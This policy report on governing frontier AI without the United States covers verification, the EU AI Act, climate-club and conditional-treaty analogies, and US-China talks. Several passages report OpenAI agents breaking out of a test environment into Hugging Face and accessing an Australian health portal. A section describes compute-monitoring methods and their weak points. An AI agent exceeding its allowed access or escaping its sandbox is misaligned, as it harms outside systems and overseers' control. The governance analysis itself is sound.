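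Members also can't see much of what happens inside a foreign laboratory. A public testing institute can examine a model once it is on sale, but training and internal use by the developer's staff and AI agents take place out of sight. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's test environment, where no foreign official was watching.

Developers in member countries can also move abroad to avoid the agreement's rules. A steelmaker that wants to escape a carbon price has to build a mill abroad, but an AI developer in Paris can rent computers in Texas, and its researchers can take jobs in California. The United States has more of these computers than any other country, so moving there is easy while it remains outside the agreement. Members can limit this by regulating where models are sold instead of where they are trained, because a developer that moves to Texas must still follow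 such a rule to sell in Paris.

Rules on sales don't help against published models, which people in member countries can copy within hours of release. Members can forbid their businesses to use such a model, but a terrorist group would ignore the ban.

Members may also become less willing to burden their own companies while the leading country's companies are exempt. At the Paris summit in February 2025, multiple other countries from the Bletchley process had refused to sign by the end of the day, according to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*. They may have had their own reasons, as Britain did. American absence does not always discourage others, since twenty countries joined the Call for Control in September 2026 without the United States.

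### A rough measure

A first estimate of what an agreement achieves depends on its coverage, how much its members cut the risky activity it covers, and the leakage rate.

Effect = coverage × cut × (1 − leakage)

An agreement without the United States and China would cover 10% of frontier development, as measured by computing power. If members halved the risky part of that development on their soil and 20% of the cut moved to other countries, the agreement would reduce risky development worldwide by 4% (0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8).

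| Members | Coverage | Cut in risky activity worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| All states except the United States and China | 10% | 4% |
| All states except the United States | 25% | 10% |
| All states except China | 85% | 34% |
| Nearly all states, including both | Just under 100% | Just under 40% |

Without the two leading countries, even a complete halt with no leakage could achieve at most 10%. Adding China to that agreement raises the effect from 4% to 10%, while adding the United States raises it to 34%.

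The leakage rate is assumed, based on the range for carbon. Using the same rate in every row probably overstates the effect of the small agreements, because climate policies tend to leak more when fewer countries take part. At a leakage rate of 60%, the first agreement's effect would be only 2%. If every country joined, development could not move elsewhere, and the effect would be 50%.

Computing power is also a rough proxy for frontier development. A cluster may answer customers' requests much of the time instead of training new models, and a model's danger also depends on its abilities and safeguards. By the UN panel's count, countries other than the United States produced about 45% of notable models in 2025. By that measure, an agreement among all of those countries would achieve 18%, not 10%.

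The formula works best where efforts add up. For weakest-link risks, it can overstate or understate an agreement's value. An agreement that covers 90% of computing power may do almost nothing to prevent the misuse of published models if one developer in the other 10% releases a dangerous model. One that covers 10% could be worth far more than 4% if the least careful developer were in a member country.

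### What outsiders can check

Even if the United States or China promised to respect a limit, other governments would want to know whether it kept the promise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one government could check whether another is complying.

To find the computing power, inspectors could count the chips in each declared data center and install cameras to check that none leave. They could also verify a chip's location remotely by timing its replies to servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Amsterdam within 10 milliseconds can be at most about 1,500 kilometers away. This check relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

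Inspectors could then check for a forbidden training run by accounting for how the chips were used. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, or 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a forbidden run would take 2 million. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 6 million of those hours, the remaining 1.2 million are too few for a forbidden run. But two such sites would have 2.4 million unexplained hours between them, which is enough, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Inspectors could confirm past work by rerunning samples of it, though they would need a data center that both sides trusted not to leak secrets.

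Another method is to limit the connections between chips. The chips in a group of 128 could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry enough data to answer users' questions but too little for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run.

A government testing a foreign model also has to know that the model it is testing is the one in use. Some chips have secure areas that could confirm this by running only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets. This can't improve the test itself, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of evaluation as still in its early stages.

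Researchers concluded that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they had enough political will. Most verification methods still needed years of research, but physical access to data centers could often make up for missing technology. A group of states without the United States can't count on that access.

Whistleblowing and employee interviews need less cooperation from the host government. An employee of an American laboratory could tell a foreign official about a broken promise without the US government's consent. The states behind the Paris Call have promised confidential channels, but they have little power to protect someone in California from losing a job.

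### The EU AI Act

Some binding foreign rules already apply to American developers. The EU AI Act covers any provider whose models or systems reach users in the EU, wherever the provider is based (Nagrath, 2026, *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*). Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026.

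The EU AI Office can escalate enforcement in three steps (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can demand documents about a model and its training. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself and ask for access to the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the company to fix the problem or, in the extreme case, to withdraw the model from the EU market. The largest fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

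The office used the first of these powers within weeks. On August 24 it sent model providers formal requests for information, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

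Meta must still comply with the Act despite refusing to sign the code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers that don't sign have to prove compliance in other ways, and Christoph adds that such providers can expect more requests for information. This may be why Google signed the code but not the Paris Call, which a company can refuse with little consequence.

The EU postponed other parts of the Act in 2026. Rules for high-risk AI systems were due that August but will now start on December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products will start on August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay does not affect the rules for general-purpose models, so it matters more for companies that use AI in sensitive areas than for frontier developers.

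A staff shortage may limit the AI Office more than the delay does. The office has 145 staff, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Christoph expects the office to find few outside experts who can evaluate a frontier model.

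The Act also gives the EU much less control over models that an American laboratory keeps for its own use, since they don't reach European users. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office did not yet have its enforcement powers. With them, it can ask questions after such an incident, but it still depends on the developer to disclose it.

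A developer can also give up its European business. Suppose it has yearly sales of €50 billion, €10 billion of them in the EU. The largest fine would be €1.5 billion, so it would rather comply with a testing rule that costs €100 million than pay the fine or leave. But if the EU demanded that it stop building more capable models, obeying could cost it far more than its European sales. European market rules can therefore secure tests and documents much more easily than a halt to development.

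The US government can't repeal the EU's AI Act, but it can make enforcement expensive for the EU. The US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU's AI code of practice (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). In July 2026, the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Trump also announced an investigation of European trade practices (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*), which can end in tariffs.

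Members of Congress had asked that month for a trade investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, but not the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). A large fine on an American frontier developer could lead them to add the AI Act, and the Commission may take that into account when it decides how strictly to enforce the law.

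Nagrath presents the American case against the Act, that compliance costs and fines could deter investment and help China catch up. This is a reason to keep the duties light, but the Act also binds Chinese developers if their models reach European users, so it does not exempt them from duties that American companies face in that market.

### Laws in California and New York

Two American states require some safety measures that the federal government leaves voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and set up anonymous channels for whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is almost identical, according to the German Marshall Fund, which counts similar bills in seven other states. Of the nine measures, Democrats proposed four, Republicans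 four, and one had sponsors from both parties.

These laws apply in the developers' home country, where a foreign regulator has no authority. But they let companies decide much of what their safety frameworks contain, and California caps fines at $1 million per violation. For a large company, that is a small fraction of the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover.

The Constitution forbids U.S. states to make treaties, so a state can't join an international agreement, but its legislature can copy the agreement's standards into state law. The German Marshall Fund recommends that European officials build ties with state lawmakers and agencies and describe the subject as catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety instead of AI safety. If California required the same incident reports as the Paris signatories, a developer could prepare one report for all of them.

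The federal government is trying to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 claims to override those that conflict with federal policy, except laws that protect children. It also created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. One ground it lists for a challenge is that forcing developers to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, and the laws in California and New York rely on disclosure. Many legal experts expect the order itself to be challenged in court, because only Congress can override state law. Congress could pass a law that does so, which would largely prevent states from regulating AI developers.

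### Promises that companies make themselves

Companies can also accept limits that their government has refused. In Seoul in May 2024, a group of developers promised to publish how they would manage severe risks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. The signatories of the Paris Call say their own commitments build on those made in Seoul. They also promise shutdown mechanisms, a commitment that applies to work inside the laboratory.

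The wording is loose. According to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, signatories will ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognized. If the competent authority for an American company is the American government, which imposes no general safety standard on frontier models, this promise may require very little. Developers also only "recognize the importance" of monitoring new abilities and of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

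*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit in Paris, considers the Call weak. The article notes that the signatories set no shared risk limits. Two developers could therefore make the same promise and accept very different levels of danger. A year earlier, in a press release for a global call on AI, CeSIA (2025) argued that separate national efforts could not manage a technology that crosses borders and that only an international agreement could.

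CeSIA's criticism accurately describes the text, which contains no penalty and creates no inspectors. A public promise can still have some effect, because employees, investors and foreign regulators can hold a company to it. But outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its promise, because developers choose their own limits and run many of the tests themselves. Oweke's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* calls the implementation and effects of the summits' declarations and pledges "uneven and unclear at best".

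OpenAI's known record is mixed. The company joined the Seoul commitments, signed the EU code, and lets the American testing institute evaluate its models before release. But Australia learned of the access to its health portal only twelve weeks later. None of these arrangements clearly entitled Australia to a prompt warning, so the delay may reflect a gap in the promises more than a breach of them. Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game also gives some reason to doubt that such pledges will hold, because most players broke theirs when they did not know where the danger began, and nobody knows where it begins for AI.

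The US government can discourage AI companies from restraining themselves by ending their federal contracts. According to Tanner and colleagues, in a memorandum of June 5, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their AI products. The order concerns government contracts and doesn't forbid anyone to sign the Paris Call.

### Chips and chipmaking machines

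The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Taiwan, home of TSMC, have potential leverage over American developers, who depend on both companies for their chips. In theory, the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could permit deliveries only to customers in countries that accept certain safety rules. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Call suggests that they should.

A restriction of this kind would affect only future chips. Clusters already in the United States would keep running, and their owners could train better models on them as methods improve. The restriction could also hurt hospitals and weather forecasters, which can use the same chips. The countries imposing it would lose sales, and perhaps access to American models.

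The United States could easily retaliate. ASML's machines contain American components, Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defense, and Nvidia is one of TSMC's most important customers. The Netherlands also moved closer to the United States by joining Pax Silica in June 2026, and Tanner and colleagues report that Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. Allies do not accept every American plan, as Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported in November, but objecting to an alliance's terms is a much smaller step than cutting off an ally's chips.

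Chip-producing countries could more realistically supply information. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onward instead of searching for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow. Other governments could use manufacturers' delivery records to estimate how fast American and Chinese computing power is growing, without entering any sites. The records would not show what anyone trained on the chips. The US government could also press manufacturers to keep the records private, since most of the buyers are American companies with trade secrets to protect.

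### Shared science, testing and incident reports

Scientific cooperation requires less consent from Washington than any of these measures. A foreign institute can test a commercially available model, publish the results and compare its methods with those of other countries. Christoph argues that if the EU's requests produce useful information about frontier models, regulators elsewhere can build on it. They could also build on test results shared through the Paris signatories' public repository.

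Model testing and incident reporting bind nobody, and much of this work comes late. Without a developer's agreement, an institute can test a model only after release, when it may be too late to prevent harm. Incident reports come only after something has gone wrong, although a report from one country can help others protect themselves.

The American government has an advantage over other governments because it can see models earlier. According to Tanner and colleagues, Executive Order 14409 lets developers volunteer to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. Officials decide in a classified process which models the order covers. The order does not specify how they should use this access beyond identifying those models, and it is unclear whether the findings will reach the American testing institute. If officials keep the findings secret, other countries will learn only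 what the American government chooses to share. The United States could also leave the international testing network, and the other members would then lose its expertise and its close contact with the largest developers.

### Weak agreements as a first step

Supporters of weak agreements hope these agreements will become stronger. The Bletchley Declaration required almost nothing of its signatories, but Oweke credits it with giving governments a common vocabulary for frontier risks. At the Seoul summit six months later, ten countries and the EU committed to a network of testing institutes, which the Paris Call now builds on. Climate diplomacy followed a similar sequence, from the 1992 convention to the Kyoto targets five years later.

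The UN has a schedule that could lead to something stronger. Oweke expects member states to review the UN's AI work between October 2027 and August 2028, using what they learn from the dialogues in Geneva and New York. They could then start work on an international legal instrument, or decide that the panel and the dialogue are ineffective and close them.

Weak agreements don't always lead to strong ones, however. By the time the summit series that began at Bletchley reached Paris in 2025, the hosts had turned from safety toward investment and adoption. The coalition experiment in Magdeburg also counts against weakening the terms to attract more members. Governments can use a weak text as an excuse to put off a stronger one by citing it as proof that they have acted.

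A voluntary text has more effect if a binding law refers to it. The EU accepts its code of practice as a way to comply with the AI Act, and could treat tests under the Paris framework the same way. France, Finland and the Netherlands are EU members that signed the Paris Call, so they could propose this. American developers that want to sell in the EU would then have a practical reason to follow a standard their own government had not signed.

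## What could bring the United States in, or make its absence matter less?

European law can require American developers to test their models, but it can't make the American government join an agreement. Climate economists and negotiators have faced the same problem for decades, and have proposed penalizing countries that stay out, making membership less risky, starting with a deal between the largest states, or going ahead without a reluctant country.

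### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed an agreement with two rules. Every member keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level, through a tax or tradable permits. To make staying out expensive, every member also puts the same percentage tariff on all goods from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making them. Nordhaus preferred a flat tariff because a charge on the carbon in each product is complicated and affects only a small part of trade.

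He tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club with a meaningful carbon price was stable, much as in the coalition model. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in most of the world. At $100, participation fell well short of full even with the 10% tariff.

One reason tariffs are much less able to induce countries to join at high carbon prices is that the cost of joining rises faster than the price. Suppose a carbon price of $25 a tonne would cost a country $4 billion a year, and each percentage point of tariff it faced for staying out would cost it $2.5 billion. A 2% tariff would cost it $5 billion, so it joins. If each further cut in emissions costs steadily more than the last, doubling the price to $50 doubles both the size of the cut and the average cost per tonne.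 The yearly cost of joining rises to $16 billion, so the tariff has to exceed 6.4% to make joining worthwhile.

The same should hold for AI. A club would need only a small penalty if it required just testing and incident reports, because those duties are light, but a very large one if it required members to stop building more capable models.

A small tariff like Nordhaus's also costs the countries that impose it little, and can even benefit them slightly, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. An AI club, by contrast, would have to restrict American models and cloud services, which its members' companies and hospitals use. This would hurt the members as well as the United States, and they would be tempted to make exceptions.

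### Why the United States led on ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful example of trade restrictions in an environmental treaty. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Parties had to ban imports of these chemicals from non-parties, and later exports to them, unless a non-party could show that it was meeting the treaty's limits. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 states, together responsible for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so the first countries to ratify knew that they would not be bound alone.

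The United States pushed for the Montreal Protocol, and the Senate approved it in 1988 by 83 votes to 0. Barrett tabulated the benefits that the American government estimated at the time. These estimates cover the period to 2165, and most of the benefits are prevented deaths from skin cancer.

| Billions of 1985 dollars, United States only | Benefits | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out the protocol | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
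| Only the United States carries it out | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |

By these figures, each dollar spent would bring the United States $65 in benefits even if no other country did anything, so it had no reason to free ride. It also had a strong reason to recruit other countries, because their participation would add $2,202 billion in benefits at no further cost to Americans. The trade ban helped recruit them and discouraged CFC producers from moving to countries outside the treaty.

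The trade ban worked because the largest markets were inside the treaty. Poorer countries also received a ten-year delay and, from 1990, money from a fund to pay for substitutes. India and China joined only after governments agreed to create that fund. Nearly every country joined, so the members rarely had to use the ban.

An AI agreement could attract the United States as the ozone treaty did only if American officials believed that it would prevent large losses at home. The Trump administration does not believe this, at least about the largest risks. CFCs also had substitutes, which DuPont, an American company and the largest CFC producer, expected to sell. An AI developer would have no substitute to sell if an agreement forbade its next model. It would lose much less under an agreement that only required tests, so the ozone comparison fits a testing agreement better than a halt on development.

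### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a version of these trade rules for AI. An International AI Organization would check whether each country has adopted and enforces shared safety standards. It would certify countries, not individual companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits governments' supervision of airlines. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The paper also proposes restricting exports of specialized AI chips to uncertified countries.

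*International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), describes a system in which each country's government would license companies that train models above a set amount of computation, and data centers could refuse to serve unlicensed companies. They cite research showing that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include an enforcement mechanism. They consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining an AI agreement, and say certification would be a powerful incentive if leading states such as the United States and China adopted it.

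This condition makes it hard to use certification to bring the United States in. In 1987 the largest economy, the United States, was inside the agreement and could close its market to outsiders. In an AI club without the United States, members would be closing their markets to the country that makes most of the products they want. If the United States led the club, it could offer chips and models to certified countries and withhold them from the rest. Certification is therefore better suited to spreading an agreement the United States has already accepted than to bringing it in.

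### American retaliation

The United States can also threaten the members of a club with tariffs of its own. EU businesses sold about €530 billion of goods in the United States in 2024, so each additional percentage point of American tariff adds more than €5 billion a year in duties, though American buyers bear part of it. By comparison, the largest fine Alphabet could face under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models is a little over €9 billion.

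The United States has used this leverage before. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and the Canadian government dropped the tax within days. That October, governments were about to vote on a charge for greenhouse gas emissions from ships. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions, and the governments postponed the decision for a year. The shipping case is the closer parallel because it concerned a multilateral rule with wide support.

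Nordhaus anticipated retaliation, so he wanted trade law changed to permit a club's tariffs and forbid countries to retaliate against them. But a government that rejects international rules on AI is unlikely to accept that change. A club could instead apply the same rule to every seller in its market, as the EU does. Such a rule can make American companies run tests without penalizing the United States itself, although the dispute over European technology law suggests that the administration would object to that too.

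### Commitments that wait for a rival

If the United States stays out mainly because it fears that China will overtake it, penalties would not address that fear. A treaty could instead bind each state only once the other has joined. The table shows the payoffs if each state signs such a treaty, based on a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that restrains its developers alone gets −1 while its rival gets 2.

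| | B signs | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A does not | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Signing can no longer hurt A. If B also signs, A gets 1. If B refuses, the treaty never binds A and both states stay at 0. The same is true for B, so the conflict disappears as long as each side can check that the other complies.

A conditional commitment is more believable with two states than with many. In the climate example with 100 countries, suppose a treaty takes effect only if all of them sign. If one refuses, the others would still gain by cutting emissions, so they would probably write a new treaty without it. The country that refused can foresee this and expects to benefit from their cuts without making its own. In the two-state example, A would lose by going ahead without B, so B can't expect it to. Conditional commitments are therefore more useful for AI than for climate, because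 only a few states lead in AI.

But naming the states that must join also gives each of them a veto. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, including the United States and China. Neither has done so, and the treaty is still not in force. Kyoto's emissions threshold gave Russia and a few others similar leverage, which they used to win easier terms. An AI agreement could limit this risk by delaying only its burdensome duties until the United States and China join, while members begin testing and incident reporting immediately.

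A condition also would not bring in a government that would rather win the race than share safety. In the model of the leader's choice, a leader that values racing at 1.08 and a joint agreement at 1 stays out even if it is certain China will join.

### A pause that depends on danger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, which depends on how risky a model is, not on which countries have joined. Developers could keep building models that use more than a set amount of computation as long as public testing institutes were convinced that the risk was acceptable. The institutes would examine each model at intervals during development, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the governments would have to make the developer pause.

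In principle, this kind of treaty should appeal to a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated. If that government is right, the institutes will find nothing alarming and its companies can keep building, so the treaty requires little of them beyond the tests. A government that expects serious danger can sign the same treaty because it provides a pause when one matters most.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design tests that are valid, reliable and complete, and they quote the British institute's statement that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A government skeptical of the risks could fear that cautious foreign testers would stop its companies on weak evidence, while a more worried government could fear that testers would miss the danger. Security rules may prevent a foreign institute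 from examining a model closely, so the institutes would probably have to accept each other's results. The United States and China would then have to trust each other's testers.

Scholefield and colleagues believe the treaty would work only if both countries joined. They accept that the public and politicians may first have to see the risk differently. They recommend starting with rules for reporting incidents, because people may respond only after concrete harm.

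### The right to leave

A state may also be more willing to join an agreement it can leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how an agreement capping the computation used to train a model should end. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, a few weaker states have not, and the signatories have no technical means of switching off each other's chips.

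Finke recommends a term of five years. During that time, a new organization would work out which conditions developers must meet before governments raise the cap, including preparation for catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If the parties can't agree on the conditions by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

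The four-month notice period is based on how quickly a rival could build a data center. In Finke's example, a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data center to house the chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it ended. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, since only about 28% of agreements in a sample of 86 had a shorter notice period.

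| Agreement | Planned duration | Notice required to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice and the treaty ended |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its part before the treaty expired |
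| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States has left twice |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, plus up to 2 | 4 months | |

A right to leave is worth most to a government that is unsure about the danger. Suppose a leading state values a permanent agreement at 1 and victory at 1.5, has an 80% chance of winning, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 15%. Racing is then worth 1.02, slightly more than the agreement, so the state stays out. Now suppose it expects to learn within a year that the risk is either 5% or 25%, with equal probability. With a right to leave, it would stay in at 25%, for a value of 1, and leave at 5%, when racing is worth 1.14. The average is 1.07, so joining is better than staying out. This calculation leaves out the danger during the first year and assumes that the state could restart the race with its lead intact.

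The right to withdraw also makes the agreement less valuable to everyone else. If the United States could leave with four months' notice, China would want to keep chips and plans ready in case it did, and American officials would suspect China of doing so. Finke sees a similar weakness in the fixed term, because developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last years preparing for a surge. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI.

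Easy exit probably helped Obama to join the Paris Agreement, but it did not keep the United States in. Still, an end date would weaken the objection that a declaration might slowly turn into global governance.

### A US-China core

Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all mental tasks. The two leading states, the United States and China, would be the first members of the executive council that governs the agreement, and other powerful states could join later. They want to keep the council small so that it can change the agreement quickly.

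The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) calculations. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and training with fewer would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and about a quarter of the number used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods produce more capable models from the same number of calculations. The second reason is also why they would restrict some research.

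Governments would enforce the limits by locating existing chips and banning anyone from keeping more than 16 advanced ones (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, 16 of them would need about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. A small laboratory could therefore break the approval rule without inspectors noticing, but it would struggle to train a forbidden model.

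Other states would join because of the two leading countries' influence, the promise of security, and access to AI computing for permitted uses. Those that refused could face sanctions, and members would be ready to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues think a deal limited to the two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and describe a series of smaller steps toward it.

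A core made up of the United States and China would solve the problem that defeats the clubs, because it would include the largest markets and the chips. It would also fit Washington's preference for making its own deals. But smaller states would have little say in the rules. China's foreign ministry has also objected to exclusive AI groups led by the United States. Asked about the American supply chain declaration in November, its spokeswoman called AI the common wealth of humanity and rejected "closed" circles, according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. China could face the same complaint if it joined a two-country council.

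### The September 2026 deal

The United States and China took a first step in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. Each government published its own account of what they had agreed, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
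| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference in names matters less than it seems. Neither text limits what a developer may build. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the summit as small steps without a major breakthrough.

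Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other. 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what it expected the November talks to settle in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would need a shared definition of major risk, and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. The talks would also cover how to bring more countries into the discussion.

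On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is close to what the Paris signatories had promised one another a day earlier, so the administration does not object to the subject. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

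A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

It is uncertain whether the November talks took place. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry in early October for the date of the first meeting, its spokeswoman referred the question to another department (华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi asked for closer coordination against security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But when Bessent listed the results of the trip, he mentioned the pledge on human involvement in military decisions but no session of the dialogue, according to AsiaOne. On November 24,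 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month.

The military pledge is just as vague so far, since neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. One consultant at the Shenzhen meetings thought they would make progress on farm trade first, since AI and chips are more contentious (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

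Even a working channel would depend on what each government learns from its own developers. The US government can't warn China about an escaped agent if the company that built it doesn't tell the government, and US federal law places no general duty on developers to report. A channel between the two countries would also not have helped Australia, which waited twelve weeks to hear about OpenAI's agent. The deal would help other states mainly if the two governments agree on definitions and reporting rules that others can later adopt.

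### Going ahead without the United States

Other governments could also decide that American membership is not worth pursuing. Luke Kemp (2017) made this case for climate in *Better Out Than In*, shortly before Trump announced the first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. He argued that the United States would miss its emissions target and cut its climate funding whether or not it stayed, but that staying would let a hostile government obstruct the negotiations. A member that openly ignored its target would also show others that they could do the same. If the United States left, the EU and China would have more room to lead.

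Kyoto offers some support for Kemp's argument. American negotiators insisted on permit trading over European objections, and the United States then stayed out of the treaty anyway. The AI record also supports Kemp. To win an American signature, the Call for Control and the Paris Call might have had to drop their specific parts, leaving something closer to the New Delhi declaration.

The collapse of COP31 shows that when a government stays away, the others may still fail to agree. A government can also obstruct an agreement from outside, as the United States did with the charge on shipping.

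The larger objection is that AI development is far more concentrated than emissions. The Paris Agreement can cover most of the world's emissions without the United States, but the United States has three quarters of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Without US membership, an AI treaty has no direct authority over most of what it is supposed to regulate.

Kemp's argument therefore holds only for some kinds of agreement. Governments can write a testing standard, a definition of a serious incident or a protection for whistleblowers without the United States, and may do it faster and better, but they can't cap the size of American training runs. On this view, it makes sense to finish the agreements that don't depend on the United States now and leave them open for others to join. Majority voting would let a reluctant country join later without being able to block decisions.

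American states could also cooperate with other countries without the federal government. According to the Chinese account, Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, said that cooperation with China might move slowly at the federal level, but California could go first and build trust. The federal government could challenge an arrangement that looked like a treaty. But California could share the incident reports it already collects under its own law, as far as confidentiality allows, and most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there.

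### Which remedy fits which cause?

Each remedy assumes a particular reason why the United States stays out, so a remedy that suits one of the four explanations can be useless or harmful if another is correct. The table also lists disbelief in the risk, which affects all four.

| Reason for refusing | Remedy that addresses it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Free riding | Trade penalties, as in clubs and certification | The members are weaker than the state they want to penalize |
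| Fear of losing the race | A US-China core, with duties that bind only once both join | Checking that the other side complies |
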